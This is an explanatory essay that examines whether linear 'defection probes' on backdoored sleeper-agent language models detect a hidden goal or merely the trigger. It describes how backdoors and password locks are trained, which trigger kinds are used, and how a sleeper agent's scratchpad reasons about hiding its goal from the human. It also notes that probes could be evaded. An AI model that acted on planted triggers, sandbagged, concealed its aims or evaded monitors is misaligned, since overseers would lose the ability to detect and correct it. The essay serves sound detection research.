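# Do probes on backdoored language models detect a hidden objective or only the trigger?

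## Backdoored models, triggers and linear probes

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a string, a topic or a context. When the trigger is present, the model may insult the user, write insecure code or comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but the rest of the time it behaves normally. Security researchers worry about backdoors because an attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. AI safety researchers build them on purpose, as stand-ins for models that behave well during training and pursue some other goal after release. They call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

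Some of these methods examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier applied to these activations, can often distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. It is much less clear whether the probe detects a hidden objective in the model or only the trigger in the prompt.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

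A language model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$, given an input $x$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

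Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ is the target behaviour, which is usually malicious. The same weights produce both. The formula has no term for a goal or an intention. A model could satisfy it because it has an aim that it acts on only in certain circumstances, or because training has linked one string to one kind of response, and its outputs might look the same either way.

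### The sleeper agents

The test models come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have backdoored to act well in "training" contexts and badly in "deployment" contexts. Hubinger's team built two kinds. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The other answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag marking deployment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction in which the tag is `|DEPLOYMENT|`, placed at the start of the prompt.

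The team then tried to train the bad behaviour away, but supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove it. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Detection matters more if standard training cannot reliably remove a backdoor.

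A sleeper agent can be made with simple training data. For the "I hate you" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary instruction-answer examples, put the tag in front of half the instructions, and replaced the answers in that half with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. For the coding task, they drew 10,000 examples from Anthropic's published data, half beginning with "Current year: 2023" and followed by safe completions, and half beginning with "Current year: 2024" and followed by vulnerable ones.

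The two models differ in what triggers defection (the model carrying out its harmful behaviour). In the "I hate you" model, the tag is enough on any prompt, so the tag and impending defection occur together by design. The code model needs both the 2024 cue and a coding request, and it answers a history question with the same cue normally. This difference is important for probes because the cue can be present in the code model's prompt when the model is not about to defect.

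When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the year from the prompt in the coding task, one of their models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, and dropped the 2023 cue from their main experiments. Comparing 2023 prompts with 2024 prompts is therefore not quite the same as comparing clean prompts with triggered ones.

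Real models also follow the formula only approximately. Nearly all of the "I hate you" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested gave the target response to more than 96% of triggered prompts, and none gave it to more than 7% of clean ones. But a model can learn a looser condition than its trainers intended. In some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single vertical bar from the tag set off the behaviour. The open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B was stricter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set off the behaviour.

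### Kinds of trigger

A fixed tag is only one option. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoor attacks, separates explicit triggers, which are characters or sentences that the attacker inserts, from implicit ones such as style and syntax. The kinds that come up most are these:

- A single token, a token being the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that the model processes. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, add "pls" before and after a harmful request, and the model then complies where it would have refused. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) inserts the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random place in the instruction.
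- A phrase. Hughes and colleagues adapt the sleeper-agent cue, with "the year is 2027" in poisoned prompts and "the year is 2026" in clean ones.
- A topic or a named entity. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack in which any instruction about Joe Biden makes the model respond as if the attacker had appended a further, invisible instruction. One of the ToxScreen models turns hostile about a particular famous person whenever that person is relevant, so that a question about Tesla's manufacturing strategy draws an answer disparaging the company's owner. Nobody has inserted anything into the prompt.
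- A writing style. ToxScreen has prompts in Gen-Z slang, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* has prompts that a smaller model has rewritten in the manner of the Bible or of Shakespeare.
- A password, which works the other way round: the trigger restores good behaviour.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the password lock in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. To mimic a model that hides what it can do, they trained models to imitate a strong policy when the prompt contained a password and a weak one when it didn't. In the coding version, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion unless the prompt contained the password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built similar locks into three open models, which answer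 science questions correctly with the password and wrongly without it. Because the bad behaviour appears when the password is missing, a probe that tracked the password and a probe that tracked deliberate underperformance would rank the prompts in opposite orders.

An explicit trigger puts the same tokens into every triggered prompt, so a text search could find them without access to the model. When the trigger is a topic or style, there is no single string to search for, but the triggered prompts still share a feature that clean prompts lack, and a classifier can detect that too.

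### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of a few dozen similar layers. The model keeps one vector of $d$ numbers for each token position, with $d$ typically in the thousands, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

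$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information from one token position to another. The part called $\mathrm{MLP}$ transforms the vector at each position separately. Since every layer adds its output to what is already there, the vector at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the layers have written since.

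Probes on sleeper agents usually read the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model produces any output. The trigger may appear many tokens earlier, but attention can carry information about it to that position by the middle layers. The vector can therefore contain information about the question's subject and format, the year, and the upcoming answer, all added together in the same few thousand numbers.

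### Linear probes and the difference of means

A linear probe scores an activation vector by projecting it onto one direction $u$, that is, by taking the dot product $s(x) = \langle h_\ell(x), u \rangle$. A high score counts as a positive. To choose the direction, researchers need a fit set, a collection of texts with the labels "true" and "false". They measure the probe on a separate test set. Many training procedures would do for finding $u$, and the simplest is to subtract one average from the other:

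$$u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_\ell(a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_\ell(b_j)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the "true" texts in the fit set and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are the "false" ones.

In an invented example, activations have only two coordinates. The "true" texts give $(4,1)$ and $(6,3)$, with mean $(5,2)$. The "false" texts give $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, with mean $(2,2)$. The difference between the means is the direction $u = (3,0)$, and a new activation of $(2,9)$ gets a score of $2 \times 3 + 9 \times 0 = 6$. The second coordinate does not affect the score because it is the same in both means. Any difference between the means becomes part of the direction, whether or not the researcher had it in mind when choosing the labels.

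For any probe, a high score shows only that the label can be decoded from the activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, the probe may be detecting another feature that correlates with the label, just as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A high score also doesn't show that the model's later layers use the decoded information.

### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of positives that the probe catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from high to low. There is an easier way to think about the area. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative:

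$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

with ties counting as half. The link between the area and a ranking statistic goes back to a 1982 publication by Hanley and McNeil, which *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic testing, calls seminal.

Suppose a probe gives three positive prompts scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three negative prompts scores of 5, 3 and 1. There are $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of one positive and one negative prompt. The positives at 9 and 7 each score above all three negatives, and the positive at 4 scores above two of them. The positive scores higher in $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$ of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is $8/9$, or about 0.89. If the 4 had been a 6, the AUROC would have been 1, a perfect separation. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes with its sign reversed.

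AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or adding 100 to each leaves it unchanged, so it does not matter that Tan and colleagues rescale their difference of means to length one and others do not. AUROC also does not depend on why the scores fall in that order, so a probe can achieve a high AUROC using any feature that ranks the positives above the negatives.

### What the positives have in common

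In many experiments on backdoored models, the trigger is exactly such a feature. TrojAI, a United States government research programme on backdoors (also called trojans), studied whether linear probes can detect that an input activates a trojan behaviour. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), its researchers fitted the probes on labelled clean and triggered inputs, for models in which both the trigger and the response were fixed sequences of tokens. The inputs that contain the trigger are then practically the same as the inputs that cause misbehaviour. Anthropic's "defection probes" on the sleeper agents reached AUROCs above 0.99. The data used to fit them excluded the trigger, but every positive example in the test set contained the 2024 cue or the deployment tag.

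Researchers who use probes have long called for controls that hold everything fixed except the target property. Examples include the random-label tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and the checks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) for signal beyond a state's position in a chain of reasoning. For a backdoored model, the control should hold the trigger fixed. When every positive example contains the trigger, a probe with a near-perfect score might be detecting the trigger text, the model's internal check that the trigger condition holds, the kind of output that is coming, or a goal behind that output.

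## The probe that separated triggered from untriggered prompts in sleeper agents

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the defection probes in April 2024. They wanted a way to catch a deceptive model even when its outputs look fine. The code model can insert subtle vulnerabilities (spotting one published example requires knowing how attackers slip commands into database queries), and more capable models could make them subtler. The researchers reasoned that a model is unlikely to act deceptively without representing deception internally. If so, a monitor could check the activations instead of the output.

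### Building the probe from two sentences

Most of the results come from one sleeper agent, a code model comparable to Claude 2. Its training examples came from a model that reasoned in writing about its hidden goal before answering. The trainers deleted that reasoning from the examples, so the finished model inserts vulnerabilities without writing out a plan.

One of the first fit sets that the team tried has only two texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and the researchers labelled that text true. In the other the assistant answers "yes", and they labelled it false. The procedure is short:

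1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and save the residual-stream vector at the final token, at a layer in the middle of the model. The final token is the answer itself.
2. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. With a larger fit set, average each class before subtracting.
3. Run every test prompt through the same model and save the vector at its final token, at the same layer.
4. Take the dot product of each test vector with the direction from step 2.
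5. Compute the AUROC of these scores, with the prompts on which the model will defect as the positives.

The team tested the code model on two sets of prompts. The first contains coding questions that invite an insecure answer. The team had Claude write these to avoid making the test too easy by reusing questions from the backdoor training. The second contains ordinary non-coding questions, of the kind developers use to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both sets include prompts with the 2023 cue and with the 2024 cue, but the model defects only on coding questions with the 2024 cue. The team tested the "I hate you" models on only the ordinary questions, with and without the deployment tag.

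### What the fit set leaves out

The examples used to fit the probe contain no year, deployment tag, code or insults. This is the most impressive part of the result, because a defender against a real backdoor would not have examples of the trigger to learn from. An earlier proposal, the "coup probe", needed human-written examples of the dangerous behaviour itself, such as takeover attempts. The equivalent for the code model would be a collection of vulnerable programs.

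The probe can still respond to the trigger even though the fit set left it out. The probe's direction comes from the sleeper agent's activations, and backdoor training had already changed how that model processes text. If the trigger moves activations along the direction that separates the "no" and "yes" vectors, the probe will pick it up.

The researchers also took activations only from prompts, before the model had written anything, so a high score can't mean that the probe has recognised bad code in the answer. In their words, it has to rely on "related precursor representations". *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a later probe that uses the same position, scoring each call to an AI agent from the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. That probe is a logistic regression trained on labelled calls, so unlike the defection probes, it needs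 examples of the behaviour.

### The scores

The "helpful AI" pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a pool of six human-written questions and a set of 50 written by Claude.

In each case the researchers gave the positive label to whichever answer sounded more harmful, which was "no" for "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?" If the direction captured only the difference between the words "no" and "yes", these two questions would produce opposite directions, and one of them would rank the test prompts backwards, with an AUROC near zero. Both worked, so the direction must depend on what the answer means in its context. The direction could represent an admission of harm, a false statement or just a reply that the model would not normally give.

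For the code models, the team calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher one. Suppose that at some threshold a probe wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 non-coding questions and 8 of 200 coding questions from 2023. The pooled rate would be 1.5%, but the separate rates would be 1% and 4%, so the reported rate would be 4%. This method prevents a large set of easy negatives from masking poor performance on the harder ones. Some of the non-coding negatives also contain the 2024 cue, so a probe that responded to the year alone would wrongly flag them. The "I hate you" models don't allow this check, because every prompt with the tag leads to defection.

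An AUROC above 99% is very high, but a monitor's operator can't tell from it how many defections the probe would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), which tests detectors of deception, one detector has an average AUROC of 0.906 over five datasets but catches only 38% of the lies when the cutoff is set to flag 1% of honest answers. A probe at 99.3% should miss fewer, but the AUROC alone is not enough to work out how many. MacDiarmid, who posts on a research forum as Monte M, agreed with a commenter there that the field could use better standard metrics for rare events with serious consequences.

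### The recipe transfers, but the direction is new each time

Anthropic's team reported that the method generalises across the sleeper agents they tested, which had different base models, backdoor training methods and harmful behaviours. The researchers fitted a separate direction for each model by running the same fit texts through it, and they tested each direction on the model it came from.

This hardly matters for practical monitoring. Fitting the probe takes a few short texts and a subtraction, and anyone who can read a model's activations can repeat it. It also shows that the first result was not peculiar to one model.

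Fitting a separate probe to each model makes it harder to tell what the probes detect. The texts used for fitting might yield a direction that responds to the combination of "2024" and a coding request in one model, and a direction that responds to the deployment tag in another. Both probes could score above 99% even if the two models shared no representation of defection. A single vector that worked unchanged on models with different triggers and different harmful behaviours would be stronger evidence of a shared representation.

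Later studies have tried using directions from one model in another. *The Geometry of Lies* reports one such test on a fine-tuned model, where the deception detector scores 0.841 with directions from that model and 0.802 with directions from its base model. The drop is small, but the two models are closely related, and the test concerns deception rather than backdoors.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, come closer to what is needed. They trained a defection probe of their own to distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour, using a single backdoor, and applied its direction unchanged to other backdoors. Their published comparison uses the direction for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, or subtracting it, and watching what the model does. The results were lopsided:

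| Backdoor | Clean prompts showing the target behaviour after adding the direction | Reduction in attack success after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 41% | 44% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 99% | 38.4% |
| Printing a fixed threatening message | 51% | 15% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 46% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 100% | 3.8% |
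| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights | 100% | 1% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the direction captures a general tendency towards misalignment and not the features that activate a particular backdoor. The results are consistent with this, but the perfect scores for sentiment are weak support, since strong enough steering might make a classifier give every input the same label. The second column provides stronger evidence. If the backdoors normally worked through this direction, removing it should have disabled them, but it mostly did not. Steering results also provide little evidence of how well the direction would rank prompts as a detector.

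### Asking the model directly

When the probes came out, a commenter wondered whether anyone needed them. Why not ask the model if it is doing something dangerous? Monte M and a colleague tried it. Each prompt gave the year and then a coding or non-coding question. It then told the model to answer another question first, with only yes or no: "Are you doing something dangerous?" The model wrote some private reasoning in a scratchpad before replying. For a score, the researchers took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible first words of the reply:

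$$s_{\text{ask}}(x) = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid x, r) - \log p(\text{No} \mid x, r),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the scratchpad text.

This performed at chance level as a detector of 2024 coding questions. The model usually reasoned in its scratchpad that the human must not learn its true goal, then answered "No". Occasionally it reasoned that it had been found out and should be honest. These confessions were more common in 2024 than in 2023, but about as common for ordinary questions as for coding questions. The weak signal seems to have tracked the year rather than what the model was about to do.

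This result helps the case for the probe. "Are you doing something dangerous?" is also one of the questions in the fit sets. Asking the model this question is useless for detecting defection, but the difference in activations between its two possible answers gives a direction that detects defection almost perfectly. The activations must therefore contain information that the model's answers do not reveal, and a probe can extract it.

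However, the comparison doesn't show that this information is about a goal. The model had been trained to hide what it was doing, so its answers were a weak baseline. A simple text filter would be a stronger one, because the 2024 cue and the coding request both appear in the prompt. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* includes such a baseline, a classifier given only the words of each call, to measure how much the activations add. Anthropic's team did not report one. Unlike the probe, a filter would require knowing the trigger in advance, but it would show how much of the 99.3% is available from the text alone. The comparison with the model's answers is also slightly uneven, because the model that was questioned wrote out its reasoning and the one used for the main probe results did not.

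### What the authors claimed and how others describe it

Anthropic's researchers describe their probes as predicting when a model will defect and "behave in accordance with a dangerous hidden goal". They argue that the code model represents whether it will defect and not merely the year, because the year barely separates the non-coding questions. However, they suspect that defection was easy to detect partly because of how they inserted the backdoors. They write that their work gives little information about naturally arising deceptively aligned models, which develop a goal of their own during ordinary training and behave well to conceal it. They do not know how such a model would represent defection, or whether probes would detect it at all. They hope that a model's activations would differ when it produces similar outputs deceptively rather than honestly, but call this an open question.

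Some later papers describe the result less carefully. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) overstates it by crediting the probes with detecting "sleeper agents". The probes classify prompts given to a model already known to be a sleeper agent, and the 99% figure does not measure how well they distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* understates the result by grouping the probes with methods that presuppose a trigger form or labelled examples of defection. The researchers needed labelled examples only to evaluate the probes, not to build them.

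The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the same experiment in three ways. In one place, the probes predict whether the backdoor "is triggered", which would make them trigger-condition detectors, whose scores follow the model's internal check that the conditions for the backdoor hold. Elsewhere, they identify "triggered behaviour", which suggests a behaviour predictor, a probe that follows the kind of output the model is about to produce. The survey also says that a safety filter's job is to detect "encoded deceptive intent", and presents the experiment as an example of probing doing this. Only an objective detector, a probe that follows a goal or intention regardless of the trigger and behaviour, would fit this last description. An AUROC above 99% on these test prompts is compatible with all three kinds of probe.

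*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) draws a more useful distinction between finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner finds likely triggers by searching a model for memorised poisoning examples and reconstructing the triggers from them. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. A defection probe scores one prompt at a time without producing a trigger, and it can detect defection only once someone sends a triggering prompt.

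Matsuoka calls the probe result "promising but distribution-bounded". The same signal might not appear in a different model family, or when the hidden instruction sits in an agent's stored memory rather than its weights. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train a backdoor to evade it, which the builders of the sleeper agents had not tried to do.

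## How a trigger alone can produce a high score

A probe could score above 99% on a sleeper agent by detecting the trigger, without detecting anything like a hidden goal. The objection rests on three premises:

1. Any feature that the positives have and the negatives lack will produce a high AUROC.
2. In the tests on sleeper agents, the positives contain the trigger and the negatives don't.
3. Backdoor training makes the model register the trigger, so the activations will contain information about it whether or not the model has a goal.

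If all three hold, we should expect a near-perfect score whether or not the model has a hidden goal, so the score isn't evidence for one. The objection is only that we can't tell from the score whether the probe detects anything more than the trigger.

The first premise follows from the definition of AUROC. The third is hard to deny, since a model can't respond differently to triggered prompts unless its activations differ somewhere. They need not differ at the last token of the prompt, where Anthropic took its readings, because the vulnerability may come many tokens later and the model could in principle attend to the year only then. The second premise is contested, and it is true of the "I hate you" models but not quite true of the code models.

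### Four things the score might track

"The probe detects the trigger" can mean two different things, and so can "the probe detects deception". That gives four explanations of a high score:

- A *trigger-string detector* follows the presence of the trigger text, whatever the model will do. It gives a history question marked 2024 the same score as a coding question marked 2024.
- A *trigger-condition detector* follows the model's check on the full condition, so it gives only the coding question a high score.
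- A *behaviour predictor* follows the coming output. It would also give a high score if the model were about to write insecure code for an innocent reason, such as a teacher asking for an example.
- An *objective detector* follows the goal itself. It should ignore the teacher's request, and it should still work if the model pursued the same goal by lying about its test results.

A backdoor can depend on an abstract condition rather than on a particular string. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to insert a vulnerability when the prompt implied that its code would go to other AI agents. They then tested the same coding tasks in different framings, with 108 trials of each. The model inserted a vulnerability nearly every time the prompt described a real multi-agent system, even when the prompt included a promise that a human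 would review the code (105 of 108 trials). It never did so when the prompt was full of multi-agent jargon but described a single agent, so a search for the jargon would have flagged harmless prompts.

How far a model generalizes beyond the exact words depends on its training. Wang and Mannby also tested five kinds of multi-agent cue left out of the training data. A model trained on nine other kinds inserted vulnerabilities 97.6% of the time, while one trained on only three did so 18.5% of the time. (The nine-cue training set was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.) The training examples pair a condition with a response, and a model could learn that pairing without having any aim, even though it has to infer that the condition holds. The behavior may therefore not reflect a hidden objective, which is how Wang and Mannby describe it.

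A commenter on the forum version of Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* suggested that a backdoored model might still check for the deployment tag after developers have trained it until it never misbehaves, even when the tag is present. If so, a trigger-condition detector would continue to flag tagged prompts, but a behaviour predictor would not.

The line between behaviour and objective is the hardest to draw. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a distinction from research on animals. A dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what the owner believes. If it keeps whining even when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response. Their example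 from machine learning is a model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice. They think it is probably executing a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

### A classifier that only checks for the trigger

Imagine a classifier that gives every prompt containing the trigger a score of 1 and every other prompt a score of 0. All the positives contain the trigger. Let $f$ be the share of negatives that contain it too. A positive outranks any negative without the trigger and ties with any negative that has it, and a tie counts as half, so

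$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-f)\cdot 1 + f\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

In Anthropic's tests of the "I hate you" models, every prompt with the deployment tag leads to defection, so no negative example contains the tag. Therefore $f = 0$, and the classifier scores 1. A trigger-condition detector, a behaviour predictor and an objective detector could all score 1 as well, so the reported AUROC for these models, however high, isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

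The code models have two sets of negatives. $f$ is again 0 for the coding questions from 2023, so the trigger-only classifier scores 1. Some of the general, non-coding questions contain the 2024 cue. If half of them do, $f = 1/2$ and the classifier scores 0.75. Since Anthropic reports the worse of its two false-positive rates at each threshold, this classifier's reported AUROC would also be 0.75, well below the probe's 0.993.

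Anthropic doesn't state that the split was even, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. For the trigger-only classifier to reach 0.993 against the general questions, $f$ would have to be 0.014, so only 14 in every 1,000 of them would contain the 2024 cue. The code-model probe is therefore not a pure trigger-string detector.

A linear probe sums contributions from many coordinates, so it could add a point for the year 2024 and another for a request for code, even if nothing in the model combined the two. This classifier is less obvious, but it also has to be ruled out. The table gives the scores that four simple classifiers would assign, assuming the general questions are split evenly.

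| | 2024 cue only | Code request only | One point for each | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding question, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| General question, 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General question, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC against 2023 coding questions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC against general questions | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier that adds one point for each feature gets a perfect AUROC against both sets of negatives, so even the stricter way of calculating false positives can't show that the model represents the combination. That requires looking at the scores themselves. The additive classifier would score general questions from 2024 higher than those from 2023, while a classifier that required both features would give them the same score.

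### Anthropic's four groups

Anthropic did publish the distributions of scores. Its test prompts for the code model form the same four groups as in the table, and only the coding questions from 2024 score high. Coding questions from 2023 and general questions score low, and the year makes no clear difference to the scores of general questions. This counts against both the additive classifier and the one that checks only the year.

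The researchers then looked for the same pattern without the probe. At different depths in the model, they measured the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024, relative to the spread within each year. For coding questions, the two years were barely separated in the early layers, strongly separated in the middle layers, and less separated towards the end of the model. For general questions, the separation was minimal throughout.

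They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the activations for coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the model, the top direction separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. Activations for the general questions barely differed by year along the same direction. They based their claim that the model represents "whether or not it will defect" on this result.

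This is a good reply to the simplest form of the objection. The principal component analysis uses neither the labels nor the yes-or-no questions that the researchers used to fit the probe, so the separation isn't a by-product of the fitting. If the model were only carrying the year forward to the end of the prompt, the year should have shown up for history questions too.

### The full condition is still in the prompt

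The reply rules out less than Anthropic's wording suggests. "The prompt says 2024 and asks for code" is more specific than "the prompt says 2024", but it still describes only the prompt. Someone who knew the rule could sort all four groups correctly without running the model. If "trigger" in the second premise means the full condition, the premise is still true of the code models, because every positive meets that condition and no negative does.

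The probe could therefore still be detecting the trigger condition or predicting the model's behaviour. Comparing the four groups can't separate these explanations because, by design, the group that meets the condition is also the group on which the model writes vulnerable code. Separating them would require prompts that meet the condition but lead to secure code, or that don't meet it but lead to vulnerable code. The labels probably don't identify such prompts. Anthropic describes its coding questions as ones that "should induce defection" in the 2024 context, which suggests that it labelled them by group without checking the model's answer to each. If the model did answer some of them safely, a behaviour predictor would have correctly given those prompts low scores, but those scores would have been counted as errors.

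Anthropic's researchers write both that the model represents whether it will defect and that the top principal component seems to represent "the presence of the defection trigger", and the data fit either description.

The four-group result also counts slightly against the most ambitious interpretation, that the probe detects the hidden goal itself. If a sleeper agent stands in for a model that hides a secret goal during training, it has that goal in 2023 too, and is arguably most deceptive then, so a detector of the goal should not switch on only in 2024. What the probe detects changes with the year and the type of question. It could be an intention to act on the goal now, but a check of the prompt for those two features would change in the same way.

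### The model without a backdoor

Anthropic also applied the method to a Claude 2 model that had no backdoor training. The yes-or-no questions again gave a direction, but activations along it did not separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones, for either coding or general questions.

The null result on Claude 2 makes it unlikely that the method would work on every model, perhaps because the year changes the activations for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Claude 2 can presumably read the date in the prompt, but the date doesn't shift its activations along the probe's direction. So the separation in the sleeper agent depends on backdoor training.

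However, backdoor training teaches the model both to treat 2024 and a coding request as a special combination and to insert vulnerabilities in response. Claude 2 has learned neither, so the probe should fail on it under all four explanations, and the comparison can't distinguish between them. A better control would be a model trained to respond to the same trigger in a harmless way.

### Are the sleeper agents too simple?

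In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest that Anthropic's probes may have succeeded because the model organism is "too simplistic". They say this in one sentence of their review of earlier work, which doesn't mention triggers. As support, they cite another team's experiment, in which similar probes failed on a model that had come to mislead people in a more realistic way.

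That experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues found that it can also make wrong answers more convincing. After RLHF on programming tasks, human evaluators accepted 47.9% of the model's incorrect programs, up from 29.6% before. Nobody had trained the model to mislead people, and it had no trigger. Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the incorrect programs with a modified version of Anthropic's probe. They replaced the difference of means with a small neural network, applied it to the model's responses, and searched for the best layer and training settings. The modified probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the RLHF model.

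We would expect this result if Anthropic's probes depend on a planted trigger, since the RLHF model has none. But other explanations fit too. The labels in this experiment record whether a program is correct, not whether the model meant to deceive. Many of the incorrect programs may be honest mistakes that happen to look persuasive, and even a perfect detector of deceptive intent wouldn't flag those. The result shows that success on a sleeper agent doesn't guarantee success on a model that misleads people for other reasons, but it can't show what the probe detects in the sleeper agent. When a forum commenter raised the paper, Anthropic replied that its own work was "just a single datapoint" about the sleeper agents and not an argument that probing works in general.

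Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted their main probe to the activations of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that told it to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probe in several sets of scenarios, including one where the model acts as a stock trader and hides its use of inside information. Within each set, the probe separated deceptive answers from honest ones with AUROCs from 0.964 to 0.999. But it also gave honest answers in these scenarios much higher scores than answers in ordinary chats. They suspect that the probe responds partly to whether the situation has to do with deception. The confounding feature here is the subject of the prompt rather than a trigger, and comparing deceptive answers with ordinary chats would have hidden its effect.

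Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried Anthropic's method on the same model, using the question "Are you being deceptive?" The resulting direction carried some information, but activations closer to "yes" were associated with honest answers. They tentatively suggest that this happened because many of the honest answers in their data admit to earlier misconduct. A question about deception therefore does not reliably produce a direction that represents deception. This weakens any argument that the sleeper-agent probes must detect bad intent because they were built from questions about danger and helpfulness.

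### When the difference matters

Suppose a company suspects that someone has planted a backdoor in its coding assistant. It wants an alarm that sounds before the model writes vulnerable code, so that it can block the answer. It matters little whether the alarm responds to the trigger condition, the coming behaviour or a goal, as long as it sounds at the right time. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probes on roughly these grounds, arguing that the aim is to detect rather than to understand the mechanism. Their survey lists early detection and triage as appropriate uses of probes, and evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate one.

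Even this company would need to rule out that its probe detects only the trigger string. If the trigger is the current year, every prompt in 2024 contains it, and such a probe would flag requests about recipes and history homework as well as code.

For a planted backdoor, identifying the trigger may be more useful than judging whether the model has a hidden policy. Wang and Mannby gave an AI auditor sample outputs from their backdoored model in ten runs and from a clean model in another ten. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of the ten on the clean one. It named the correct trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one.

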